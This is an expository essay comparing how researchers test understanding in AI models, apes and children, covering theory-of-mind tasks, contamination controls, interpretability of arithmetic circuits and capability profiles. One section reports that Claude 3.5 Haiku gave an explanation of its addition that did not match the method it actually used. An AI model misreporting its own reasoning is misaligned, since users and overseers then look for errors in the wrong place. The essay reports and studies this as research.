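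The usual sign of understanding a false belief, one that no longer matches the facts, is expecting someone to search where an object used to be. Both groups of apes had watched the same behaviour on film, so a rule about that behaviour cannot explain the difference between them. A sceptic may still argue that the apes were generalising from what they could do behind the barrier, without any idea of belief.

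### False-belief stories for language models

A false-belief test for children is usually a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Very young children tend to say the box, and older ones the basket. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave similar stories to language models. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

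Tomer Ullman then altered the stories slightly, and the models' performance fell sharply. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, so she will believe it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, but the model still predicted that Sam would believe the label.

The change is a good control because a system that completes the familiar story will now give a different answer from one that works out what Sam can see. But one wrong answer doesn't show which part of the reasoning failed. The model may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn, which is a fact about plastic rather than minds. A tester could check by asking whether Sam can see what is in the bag. If the answer is yes and the model still predicts that she expects chocolate, it has failed to connect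 what she sees with what she believes.

Both sets of results are too old to describe current models. Ullman's argument still applies, though: passing his altered stories would not show that a model has theory of mind, because these tests rely on assumptions about how people solve them. That is a good reason to want other evidence, but not to discount every possible success, because then no result could count in a model's favour.

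Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, tested whether models act on what they can predict. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to it. In rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock, a player with literal theory of mind predicts rock, and one with functional theory of mind also plays paper. Leading open models could predict well, depending on the prompt, but struggled to adapt even when their partners behaved very simply. As with PotARCin, testing a second use of the same knowledge revealed a weakness that a single question would have missed.

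### When the test is in the training text

Unlike the horse Clever Hans, language models learn from text about the abilities they are tested on. This text includes psychology textbooks, copies of famous tests with the right answers, explanations of those answers, and countless ordinary descriptions of people who believe, expect and misunderstand things. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a related difficulty in judging whether an AI system is sentient the gaming problem. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling. It can also reproduce the signs of understanding, without any intention to deceive.

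A model that answers "the basket" because the Sally story usually ends that way is repeating a memorised answer. It has learnt something more general if it has picked up from thousands of stories how what people see affects what they believe, and can apply this to a story unlike any of them. People also learn much of what they know from other people's words, so learning an ability from text doesn't by itself disqualify it.

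Pfungst dealt with a similar problem by asking Hans questions that nobody present could answer. A tester cannot remove the human text from a trained model, but several controls still work, provided that she knows what each leaves open:

| Control | What a pass makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New items in a familiar form | The model recalled those exact answers | It recalled a pattern that the new items share |
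| Altered items for which the familiar answer is wrong | It completed a familiar story or puzzle | It recalled the altered version, if that is public too |
| Invented names, objects and rules | It recalled facts about real ones | It used a shortcut in how the items were built |
| Several uses of the same knowledge | It had learnt one kind of question | It had practised each kind separately |
| Training a new model without the relevant text | It learnt the answers from that text | Similar passages escaped the filter |

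A new paraphrase of the Sally story is a weak control, because a model can still answer correctly by repeating the familiar ending. Asking the model whether it has seen the story before is weaker still, because a model has no reliable record of its training text. Altered items are much better controls, but they lose value once researchers publish them. Ullman's transparent bag item has been public since 2023, and a model trained after that may have read both the story and the explanation of the trick.

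Training a new model on filtered text gives the tester the most control, but it is expensive and has so far been practical mainly for small models. A tester working with a commercial model can instead write private items, generate new ones for each round, and choose details at random, such as who leaves the room, what each person can see, and how many times the object moves. If the details vary enough, hardly any of the exact stories will exist in the training text. The tester can calculate the right answer to each story from what the characters have seen. If a program that always names the object's first location scores 90 per cent on the same stories, a model's score of 90 per cent is no evidence that it understands beliefs.

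## Whether an unhuman method can count as understanding

Good controls can rule out the most likely shortcuts, but they don't show how a model reaches its answers. Researchers might look inside a model that passes them all and find a method that no person would use. Millière and Rathkopf would still credit the model with the ability if the method is general and flexible. Rejecting the method only because it is unhuman would be mechanistic chauvinism.

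The criterion easily separates a table of memorised sums from a general method of addition, but real networks are harder to judge.

### Adding by turning a circle

Researchers know most about small networks that do clock arithmetic, or modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to do this arithmetic on a 113-hour clock. They trained the networks on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and the networks eventually got nearly all the others right.

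Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method. On the 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, it goes like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The cosine is 1 when there is no gap and −1 when the two are on opposite sides. The answer 1 is at 30°, so it gets the highest score.

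The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them by two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 300° and 90°, the first rule gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.

A slide rule adds by laying two lengths end to end. Moving around a circle suits clock arithmetic better because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the numbers wrap around automatically.

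With only one circle, neighbouring answers almost tie. On the 12-hour clock, the answer 2 scores 0.87 against 1 for the right answer, and on a 113-hour clock the nearest rival would score more than 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore used five circles, which turn at different speeds. Here is the 12-hour sum again with a second circle, on which each hour is 150°:

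| Possible answer | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The highest-scoring answers are 12, 1 and 2 on the 30° circle and 6, 1 and 8 on the other, so only 1 scores high on both.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles made the network's answers markedly worse. Keeping only the five circles' contributions made the answers better, cutting the error measure by 70 per cent. The network therefore relied on the circles for its correct answers, and the rest of the output made them slightly worse.

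No child learns to add this way, but the network solved almost 9,000 sums that were not in its training data. Within clock arithmetic, it meets Millière and Rathkopf's criterion.

### Memorised answers that hide a general method

The same network would have looked like a rote learner for much of its training. It memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes through them. It formed the circles over the next 8,000 passes, but still did poorly on new sums. Its results improved suddenly only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. Researchers call such late, sudden success grokking. Training penalised large internal numbers, and the circles could produce the answers with smaller numbers than memorisation needed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers had acted as "noise" that badly hampered the general method.

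After 9,000 passes, the network had already formed a general method, but it gave perfect answers to the training sums and poor answers to the rest. A tester who examined it then would reasonably have concluded that it had only memorised. Millière and Rathkopf use this case to show that interference from another mechanism can hide competence.

The case doesn't justify assuming that a failing model has a hidden method. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by measuring how well the network did with its five circles alone, and they knew which five to keep only because they had studied the finished network.

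### One method or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and reported that some used a new method instead of adding angles. They called adding angles the Clock, and called the new method the Pizza because it works inside the circle rather than round its edge.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers and checks which line through the centre it lies on. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the halfway point lies at 195°, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line, and every other answer has its own line.

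The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A judge who looked at one circle would call the method unreliable, so the criterion has to apply to the whole network.

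Later researchers have questioned whether there are two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a Clock network that Zhong's group had published. They found the Pizza's halfway points in the early processing of both kinds of network, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed that all these networks follow one abstract strategy, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the right answer is the one all the groups share. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in several ways.

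Whether two systems use the same method therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The networks' method is nothing like a person's when described in terms of sines and cosines. But it can also be described as narrowing down candidates, which resembles what a person does when told that a number is odd, lies between 20 and 30 and is a multiple of 9. Anyone who wants to reject a method as unhuman would first have to justify the level of detail used in the comparison.

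### Addition in large language models

Language models learn addition alongside everything else in their training text, and researchers disagree about what method they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including Llama3-8B, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons (small processing units) respond to particular patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron favours answers between 150 and 180. If a second favoured answers ending in 8 and a third favoured answers below 165, the only answer favoured by all three would be 158.

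Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by about 29 points on average, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised answers.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of Llama3-8B. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. A straight line records the number's size, and circles record where it falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 27 and 57 are at the same point on the circle for 10 because both end in 7. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix of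 the answer, much as the small networks turn a circle.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's internal state for a number in one sum and inserted it into a different sum, which pushed the model towards the first sum's answer. Inserting only the part of the state that the helix describes had about 86 per cent of the full effect for addition, but only about 66 per cent for multiplication by 1.5. The helix therefore explains much of how the model adds, but the model seems to represent something more for other tasks.

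The two accounts may describe the same process in different terms. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the circle for 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circles but consider them only part of the mechanism.

Calling a model's method a "heuristic" or an "algorithm" does not settle whether the model is competent. Column addition also relies on memorised facts, but its rule for carrying combines them correctly every time, while the models' heuristics combine less reliably. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B scored 98 per cent, GPT-J 80.5 and Pythia 77.2. Even 98 per cent is weak evidence that the method works generally, because many of these sums could have been in the model's training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, so its method may not extend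 to them unchanged.

Using the same method for another task is better evidence of understanding. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 back into February. A table of sums would not be enough, because the model also has to recognise that a question about months requires addition.

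### When the stated method is not the one used

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

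The model's explanation described the school method, which adds 36 and 59 correctly but isn't how the model added them. Under the generality criterion, the inaccuracy doesn't count against the model's ability to add. It does matter to a user who reads the explanation to find out where the model might go wrong. She would look for a mistake in carrying, when the weak point might be the estimate of size.

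This kind of tracing has limits. Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified copy of the model, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Recognising pictures by features people miss

The critics' best-known evidence that machines do not see as people do comes from image classifiers. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. It still looked like a panda to people, but a classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published experiments with pictures that had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, but the classifiers mostly labelled the pictures "elephant" because they relied more on texture than on shape.

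This is strong evidence against the claim that those classifiers recognised objects as people do. It is weaker evidence that they had learnt nothing real about the objects. Another experiment from 2019, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, shows why:

1. They altered photographs almost invisibly so that a classifier gave each one a wrong label. A photograph of a dog might now count as a cat.
2. They adopted the wrong labels, so the dog was filed under "cat".
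3. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The training pictures would have looked wrongly labelled to a person, but the new classifier recognised real cats and other objects far more often than it would have by chance. It could only have learnt this from the nearly invisible features, so these must also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what they show.

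Buckner argues that calling a classifier's response to an adversarial example an "error" may assume a human viewpoint, because the classifier may have detected a useful pattern that people can't see. He leaves open whether such patterns belong to the world or are artefacts of how networks process images.

Buckner's point is more persuasive about the features than about the label. A birdwatcher who hears a recording and reports a nightingale has relied on a good sign of nightingales but is still wrong, because there is no bird. Similarly, the animal in Goodfellow's photograph was a panda, whatever features the classifier detected, so "gibbon" was wrong from any viewpoint. The elephant-skinned cat is different, because no such animal exists and neither "cat" nor "elephant" is simply true.

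Criticizing a classifier by the generality criterion is more precise than objecting that "it doesn't see as we do". Texture helps identify animals in ordinary photographs but is a poor cue in line drawings, so if the task includes drawings, a classifier that depends on texture is less general than one that can also use shape. For sorting fabrics, texture may be the right cue. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the same kind of network relied more on shape after training on pictures with misleading textures, so its reliance on texture had come partly from its training pictures. All these experiments used the classifiers of their time, and newer models need separate tests.

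### How general is general enough

Millière and Rathkopf do not say how many cases a method must cover. Clock arithmetic shows why a count would not be enough. A table of all 12,769 sums on the 113-hour clock would give the same answers as a perfect network, and there are no other sums on which it could fail. The network differs from the table because it learned from a minority of the answers and worked out the rest. "New" therefore has to mean new to the system, so a tester needs to know what the system was trained on.

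People do not meet a demanding version of the criterion either. An adult who can add numbers of any length on paper may lose track when adding two six-digit numbers in her head. Most people would still say that she can add, because the failure is in her memory rather than her method. Anyone who makes this allowance for her should make it for a machine with the same limitation, rather than hold the machine to a standard that people do not meet.

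Millière and Rathkopf make this allowance only when the cause of a machine's mistake lies outside the parts that produce its successes. Nikankin and colleagues compared arithmetic problems that Llama3-8B got right with ones it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristics on average, but those heuristics gave the right answer less support. On this evidence, the mistakes came from the same parts as the successes. They therefore count against the model's competence at arithmetic but do not erase it, because the same heuristics gave the right answer to many other problems.

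### A general method for the wrong concept

A method can work on every new case and still be a method for a different task from the one being tested. Suppose someone tests whether the 113-hour network can do ordinary addition and happens to choose only sums below 113. The network will get them all right, but it will answer 7 when given 60 + 60. That is the correct answer on a 113-hour clock, because the network's method is for clock addition rather than ordinary addition.

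A method needs more than generality to count as understanding a concept. It must also give the right answers across the cases the concept covers, including those that distinguish that concept from similar ones. Some of the unintended rules that models found for ConceptARC puzzles were general but did not meet this requirement.

People usually decide which cases a concept covers. Mathematicians define addition, for example, and biologists decide what counts as a cat. Human standards therefore have a legitimate place in the criterion for understanding, because they determine which answers are right, though not how a system has to reach them.

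### Reading human concepts into a network

Applying the criterion requires knowing what method a system uses, but researchers may see their own concepts in a network's internal workings. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can extract a feature or circuit from a large network even if it contributes little to what the network does. A researcher who finds a pattern that looks like carrying the one in addition may conclude that the model adds this way, even if the pattern has no effect on its answers.

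Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They defined their types of heuristic by patterns that people can recognise, and left neurons without such patterns unclassified. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a cycle of 100 in their helix partly because people count in tens. To check that the helix wasn't just flexible enough to fit anything, they also fitted it to the same numbers in a scrambled order, and it no longer had the expected effect on the model's answers.

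Human expectations can also make a network look less orderly than it is. Small networks can learn to add and multiply numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but earlier researchers found the internal patterns for multiplication dense and hard to interpret. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those researchers had looked for the cycles that suit addition. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

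On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, 3 + 4 = 7. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ is equivalent to 3¹, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 24 is 3 more than 21, a multiple of 7. When researchers look for cycles in the exponents instead of in the numbers themselves, the dense pattern reduces to a few clear cycles.

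The best protection against both mistakes is to predict what changing the supposed mechanism will do, then change it and check. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found internal features that they labelled "Texas". If the label was right, replacing those features with the ones for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. They had fixed their labels before seeing the results of such experiments, so they could not adjust the labels to fit.

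## How partial understanding can be tested and described

Tests of a single ability often give mixed results, as when a model states a rule correctly and then misapplies it. Psychologists used to ask a yes-or-no question about such results, such as whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Many researchers who study animals and infants now ask which parts of the ability a subject has and under what conditions each part fails.

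### What chimpanzees know about what others know

David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. For about 20 years, most laboratory results suggested that it does not. In a 1996 experiment, young chimpanzees begged for food even from a person with a bucket on his head. The results changed after 2000, when experimenters let chimpanzees compete with one another for food.

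In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) turned the competition into a game. Two chimpanzees faced each other across a table with three buckets, and an experimenter hid food in two of them. The subject chimpanzee saw both pieces go in, but its rival saw only one. They then took turns choosing a bucket, and neither could see the other's first choice.

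A subject that chooses second should take the piece its rival did not see, because the rival has probably taken the other one. If the subject chooses first, both pieces are still there and either will do. According to the published counts, leaving out choices of the empty bucket, the ten chimpanzees took the piece their rival had not seen about 60 per cent of the time when they chose second and 50 per cent when they chose first. For six-year-old children choosing toys, the figures were about 76 and 40 per cent.

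The difference is small for the chimpanzees, but it counts against a rival explanation that Kaminski and colleagues call the "evil eye", in which a chimpanzee simply avoids any food that a competitor has looked at. If so, it would have avoided that piece whether it chose first or second.

The second experiment tested false beliefs. Both players watched the experimenter put good food, such as banana, under one of three cups. The experimenter then lifted the food out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes while a screen blocked the rival's view. The rival always chose first. The subject could then try the cup where it had last seen the good food, or settle for a piece of apple that only it could reach.

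| What the experimenter did | Did the rival see it? | Where the rival should look | Is the banana likely to be left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the banana back | Yes | The right cup | No |
| Moved the banana | Yes | The right cup | No |
| Put the banana back | No | The right cup | No |
| Moved the banana | No | The old cup, which is wrong | Yes |

The eight chimpanzees tried for the banana more often when the rival had not seen the last step. But they did so equally often whether the experimenter had moved the banana or put it back, a difference that six-year-olds did respond to. The chimpanzees apparently kept track of whether the rival had seen the last step, but did not work out where the rival would therefore look.

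Three-year-olds ignored what their competitor had seen, although other tests suggest that much younger children understand when somebody knows something. The game may have overloaded their memory. The chimpanzees succeeded when the game tested knowledge, so its basic demands cannot explain why they failed when it tested false beliefs. Kaminski and colleagues suggest instead that chimpanzees may be unable to represent beliefs, that they may be unable to resist the cup where they know the food is, or that understanding false beliefs may depend on years of conversation.

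In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello returned to that question, which had been posed in 1978. They found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, intentions, perception and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

### False beliefs in looks and in choices

That answer lasted eight years, until Krupenye, Kano and colleagues published *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed short films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded their eye movements. In one film, a man watches somebody in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is indoors fetching a stick, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man comes back and walks towards a point between the haystacks. An ape that expects him to act on his false belief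 should look first at the haystack where he last saw King Kong.

In another version, the man also sees King Kong change haystacks before he goes indoors, so the second haystack is the right answer. An ape could not do well in both versions by always looking at the first hiding place or always looking at the last.

The effect was modest. The haystack film alone produced a trend that was not statistically significant. When the same apes watched it again, 19 looked first at the right haystack and 12 at the wrong one, which could easily be chance. The two rounds together gave a statistically significant result, and a second film, about a stolen stone, gave a clearer one. The 22 apes that saw both films and had looked ahead correctly in at least one practice scene averaged 0.95 first looks at the right place and 0.41 at the wrong one.

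Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017), in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes’ ability to anticipate*, consider why apes passed this test after failing earlier ones. Looking may draw on an implicit understanding that does not guide deliberate choices. Watching the films was also less demanding, because the apes did not have to resist reaching for food. The films were also more gripping than those made for human infants, in which the apes had lost interest.

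A simpler explanation is that the apes expected the man to go wherever he had last seen King Kong, and had no idea of what he believed. Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, and tested whether apes would use another's belief in deciding how to help. A man put an object in a box, and an assistant moved it to a second box. The man then tugged at the first box, which was locked and empty. He presumably wanted the object if he had missed the move, but if he had watched it, he must have wanted the box open for some other reason. The apes unlocked the box containing the object in 76.5 per cent of trials when he had missed the move and 53.1 per cent when he had watched. Buttelmann and colleagues acknowledge that the apes may still have recognised only that he didn't know where the object was. The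 2019 experiment with the see-through barrier is better evidence that apes don't just follow rules about behaviour, though like the King Kong experiment, it measured only where they looked.

The infant test on which the ape films were based has been hard to replicate. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated it with 160 two-year-olds and the help of two of the original experimenters. Only about half the children looked where the person was about to act, so the researchers could not tell what the children thought she believed. In a larger project, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, adults' eye movements distinguished a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one, but toddlers' did not do so as predicted. These failures do not cancel the apes' results, which came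 from different films, but they remove one reason for trusting the method, its earlier success with children.

A description of chimpanzees' abilities now needs several entries:

| Part of the ability | Evidence in chimpanzees |
|---|---|
| Tracking what others can see and hear | Strong, from several kinds of experiment |
| Telling deliberate acts from accidents, and unwilling partners from unable ones | Strong |
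| Tracking what others have seen a moment ago | Good, though the effect in the bucket game was small |
| Expecting others to act on a false belief, as shown by looks or help | Some, but disputed |
| Using another's false belief in their own choice of food | None in the tests so far |

The entries do not hold for every chimpanzee. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) reports that apes with more experience of people are better at following a pointing finger, and that human cultures differ in how much people point. A profile therefore has to specify whose abilities it describes and how those individuals grew up.

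New findings also need the controls used in earlier studies. In 2025, Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when their human partner does not know where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the practice trials had taught the bonobos that a partner who saw the food hidden would hand it over even if they did not point. The bonobos may therefore have learnt only when pointing was unnecessary.

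### Where an ability breaks down

A signature limit is a characteristic point at which an ability fails. It can reveal how a subject does something, because methods that succeed on the same easy cases tend to fail on different hard ones.

Tracking small numbers of objects shows how this works. Suppose an animal watches an experimenter drop pieces of food into two buckets and then chooses one. It might keep a separate record of each piece, with room for three per bucket. Or it might form a rough impression of each total, which becomes less exact as the total grows. Psychologists have proposed both kinds of process in infants and animals, and the two predict different failures:

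| Pieces in the two buckets | Separate records, up to three | Rough impression of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 4 and 8 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10 and 20 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10 and 11 | Fails | Fails |

An experimenter who offered only one piece against two would learn nothing about the method. Four against eight separates the two processes.

An apparent limit can also come from the test. According to *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, apes reliably track one hidden object but struggle with more than one. They may be unable to keep track of several things of any kind, the limit may apply to objects but not to hidden companions, or the tests may have been too demanding. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters have to vary what is hidden and how demanding the task is, and see whether the limit stays the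 same.

The way an AI model's score falls as puzzles get longer can also help explain its errors. Occasional slips lower the score gradually. A sudden drop, like the clock-arithmetic network's on larger ordinary sums, suggests that the method is missing something or that the model has hit a fixed limit, such as the maximum answer length.

### From infants and animals to models

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist, compares testing a language model with meeting an alien intelligence. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a passage from his essay *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* in which he says a scientist might ask whether the aliens have the same concepts as people, understand other minds, or can reason about cause and effect. Psychologists have long asked these questions about children, and Frank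 thinks their methods will help with models. The questions are separate, and the answers might differ for the same alien.

The most direct way to compare children, animals and machines is to put them in similar situations. Matthew Crosby and colleagues developed the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena in which an AI agent looks for food in tasks modelled on animal experiments. In some tasks, the agent has to go round a barrier to reach the food. People can do the same tasks on a screen.

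Testing children and language models in the same arena removes many accidental differences, but not all. A child sees the arena and steers with a controller, while a language model may have to work from still pictures or written descriptions and reply with typed commands. If the model fails to find food behind a wall, it may have lost track of the food, or it may have misjudged how far a command would turn it. A second task with the same commands but no hidden food would help show which happened.

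### Ability minus demand

Testers can make such comparisons more precise by rating each task for how much of each ability it demands. Psychologists have long used a simple formula of this kind to score exams:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

Here *e* is about 2.718. The chance of success is 50 per cent when ability equals demand, 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher, 88 per cent when it is two units higher, and 27 per cent when it is one unit lower.

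Suppose a model solves 88 per cent of a set of text puzzles that demand 1 unit of abstract reasoning. Its reasoning ability must be about 3, since 3 − 1 = 2. The tester then presents equally hard puzzles as pictures, which also demand 2 units of vision, and the model solves only 24 per cent. If it has to succeed at both parts, and the two are independent, then

0.24 = 0.88 × P(success at the visual part),

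so the chance of success at the visual part is about 27 per cent. The model's visual ability is therefore one unit below the demand of 2, which makes it 1.

This profile can now predict the model's scores on puzzles it has not tried:

| New puzzles | Prediction from the profile | Prediction from the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with visual demand 0 and reasoning demand 1 | 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 64% | 56% |
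| Text with reasoning demand 4 | 27% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the tester has given the model equal numbers of text and picture puzzles and knows only its overall score. The hard text puzzles are the better test of the profile because the two predictions for them are far apart. If the model solved about half of them, the profile would be wrong, even if it had fitted the earlier results well.

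When there are many abilities to estimate, a computer can search for the set of values that makes the observed results most probable. But the tasks have to require different combinations of abilities. If every puzzle that needed good vision also needed hard reasoning, no calculation could separate the two.

The ratings are the weakest part of the method, because raters may miss a demand that is hard only for a machine. For example, if the ratings don't cover the way tokens split up long numbers, testers would mistake the resulting errors for poor arithmetic. A shortcut causes the opposite problem, since a model that relies on one may solve puzzles rated as very demanding and fail easy ones where the shortcut does not work. When a model's results do not fit any set of abilities, the tester should look for a missing demand or a shortcut.

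### A profile of "inside"

The same approach works for a single concept. Suppose a tester wants to know what a model has grasped about "inside" and "outside", one of the pairs in ConceptARC. Each new grid contains a closed loop and some dots, and the solver has to recolour the dots inside the loop. Some loops are U-shaped, and a dot in the notch has walls on its left and right but is still outside. A program that counts any dot between two walls as inside would recolour that dot by mistake.

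The scores below are illustrative, not results from a real model:

| Use of the concept | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply it in text | Recolour the right dots in grids written as digits | 94% |
| Apply it in images | Do the same from pictures | 35% |
| Apply it with renamed symbols | Do the same in text after the tester changes which digit stands for which colour | 91% |
| Explain it | Write a rule that people can follow correctly on new grids | 88% |
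| Notice violations | Spot the mistake in a finished grid | 55% |

The average is about 73 per cent, which describes none of the five. The tester learns more by following up the two low scores.

For the images, she can ask the model to copy each picture out as digits, since the models that Beger and colleagues tested often misread the pictures. If this model's copies are wrong, the low score reveals little about whether it understands the concept "inside". If the copies are right and it still recolours the wrong dots, it has trouble using the concept when it starts from a picture.

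In half of the violations, a dot outside a closed loop was recoloured, and the model detected 84 per cent of these. In the other half, the dots within a loop were recoloured even though the loop had a gap and so enclosed nothing, and the model detected only 26 per cent. It flagged just 6 per cent of the correct grids, so it was not calling everything a mistake.

This looks like a signature limit. The model can tell which side of a wall a dot is on, but it seldom checks whether the wall is complete. Its high score in text could not have revealed this, because all those loops were closed. Before accepting this explanation, the tester should make the gaps wider and run each grid several times. A one-cell gap may be hard to find in rows of digits, so she should also give people the same rows and count how many gaps they miss.

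She can then write a description that somebody else could check: given text, the model identifies what is inside a closed loop, including a U-shaped one, whichever digits stand for the colours. It can explain the concept to people, but it usually treats a loop with a gap as closed. Its ability with pictures is unknown until the copying test is done.

### Four verdicts on one profile

A judge applying Morgan's canon would accept, based on the U-shaped loops, that the model has something better than the two-walls shortcut, but would not yet credit it with the concept "inside", because a method that follows walls without checking for gaps explains most of the scores.

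Critics who think judging AI by human standards hides its competence would point to the pictures, where poor vision may conceal a sound grasp of the concept. They might also blame poor vision when the model misses a gap, and the wider gaps would test that explanation. If the model still missed a gap ten cells wide, they should drop the explanation.

An evidentialist would weigh each score by comparing how probable it is if the model has the concept and if it doesn't. The low score on images is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a model with the concept but poor vision would probably score low too. Missing wide gaps is much stronger evidence, because a system that understood what makes a loop closed would rarely miss them. She would conclude that the model has part of the concept, and would be fairly confident about which part is missing.

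Defenders of a human standard would disagree about these scores. Someone who thinks understanding needs a living body would say that none of them are relevant. A psychologist who wants to know whether the model is like us would ask how people score on the same five tests. Someone who had to work with the model would worry most about the gaps, because a human colleague who can explain "inside" so well would normally notice an open loop.

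These judges could still agree about what the model will do with the next open loop. They disagree mostly about how much of the concept a system needs before the word applies, and in one case about whether any score would be enough.

### Whether a profile avoids the question

A critic may say that all this is evasive. Someone asked whether the model understands, and the answer was a table.

When people need a yes or a no, for example to decide whether to use the model, a profile can provide one for a stated purpose. The illustrative model may be good enough for a company that wants to sort drawings in which every outline is closed and can supply them as text, but it is useless for finding holes in fences. A single verdict on whether the model "understands inside" would be misleading for one of these uses.

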